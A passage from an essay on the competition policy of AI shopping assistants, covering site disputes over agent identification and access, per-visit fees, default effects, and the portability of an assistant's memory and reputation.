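Site owners have good reasons to want some control over agents. Constantin reports that Amazon complains Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Amazon compares shopping agents to food-delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In the Perplexity case, it also complained about the cost of tracking and blocking the agent. A thief with stolen passwords might use an account much as a legitimate agent does, so a shop that can't tell them apart has reason to distrust legitimate agents too.

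The agents' makers dispute this. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods because they are in secure storage. Perplexity argued that Amazon mainly wanted to protect its advertising. Amazon denied this and said the assistant would make shopping worse, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the appeals court found that banning Comet "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute warned the court that a broad reading of hacking law could also affect journalists and researchers who use similar tools to study online platforms with the permission of the platforms' users.

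Security and advertising can both be real concerns for a site, and identification is the hardest issue to settle. If an agent identifies itself, the site can check its record but can also block it easily. Hiding makes it easier for an agent to get in, but gives the site a reason to be suspicious. A rule could require agents to identify themselves and, in return, allow a dominant site to refuse them only for stated reasons such as fraud. Tokens that grant limited access would also reduce the risk to passwords, but a site has to agree to issue them.

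Agents may also visit far more sites than people do. If a person looks at three shops before buying a kettle and an assistant checks 60, the shops handle 20 times as many visits for the same sale. At a tenth of a cent per visit, the assistant's search would cost six cents, but at a dollar per visit it would cost $60, more than the price of most kettles, and the assistant would stop comparing. To tell a reasonable fee from a disguised ban, a regulator would need to know what it costs the site to serve an agent.

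Amazon's comparison with restaurants fits small businesses better than it fits Amazon. Customers can order from another restaurant if one leaves a delivery app, but if a marketplace with millions of sellers blocks an AI assistant, many of those sellers may have no other way to reach the assistant's users. A duty to admit agents therefore makes more sense for intermediaries that many people depend on than for every website.

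### Staying with the default

A route open to everyone has little effect if people don't use it. In August 2024, an American court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers. Users could change the default, but many never did.

Assistants could follow the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 shoppers can choose any assistant, but 900 keep the one that came with their phone. If that assistant leaves a shop off its lists, the shop in practice loses access to those 900 shoppers, although all of them could switch. The assistant's operator could therefore charge shops for a place on its lists, even though it isn't essential in Goyal and Vega-Redondo's sense.

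An assistant's memory gives people another reason to stay with it. After two years, an assistant may have stored its user's clothing sizes, allergies and favourite airlines. Suppose a rival costs $3 a month less, saving $72 over the next two years. If teaching it the same things would take six hours, and the user values their time at $15 an hour, switching would take $90 worth of time and wouldn't be worth it. If the user could transfer most of the old assistant's memory and spend only one hour on corrections, switching would leave them $57 better off.

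The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people take data they have provided to one company and give it to another, under certain conditions. The Digital Markets Act adds continuous access to data that people provide to, or generate by using, the services of large platforms designated as gatekeepers. But when someone switches AI assistants, the new one may not be able to use the old one's notes, and the old one's conclusions about the user may not count as data the user provided.

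Reputation is harder to move than memory because other people have to believe it. A translation agent with 400 good reviews on one platform starts with none on the next. The first platform could digitally sign the reviews to prove that nobody had altered them. But it has little reason to help a popular agent leave, and new customers would still have to judge whether the reviews were honest.

Easier switching could even help the largest assistant grow. A transfer file makes it as easy to move from a small assistant to the largest one as the reverse, and many people might prefer whichever assistant already works with the most shops. The largest assistant's operator would still have less freedom to raise prices, as long as its users had a good enough rival to move to.
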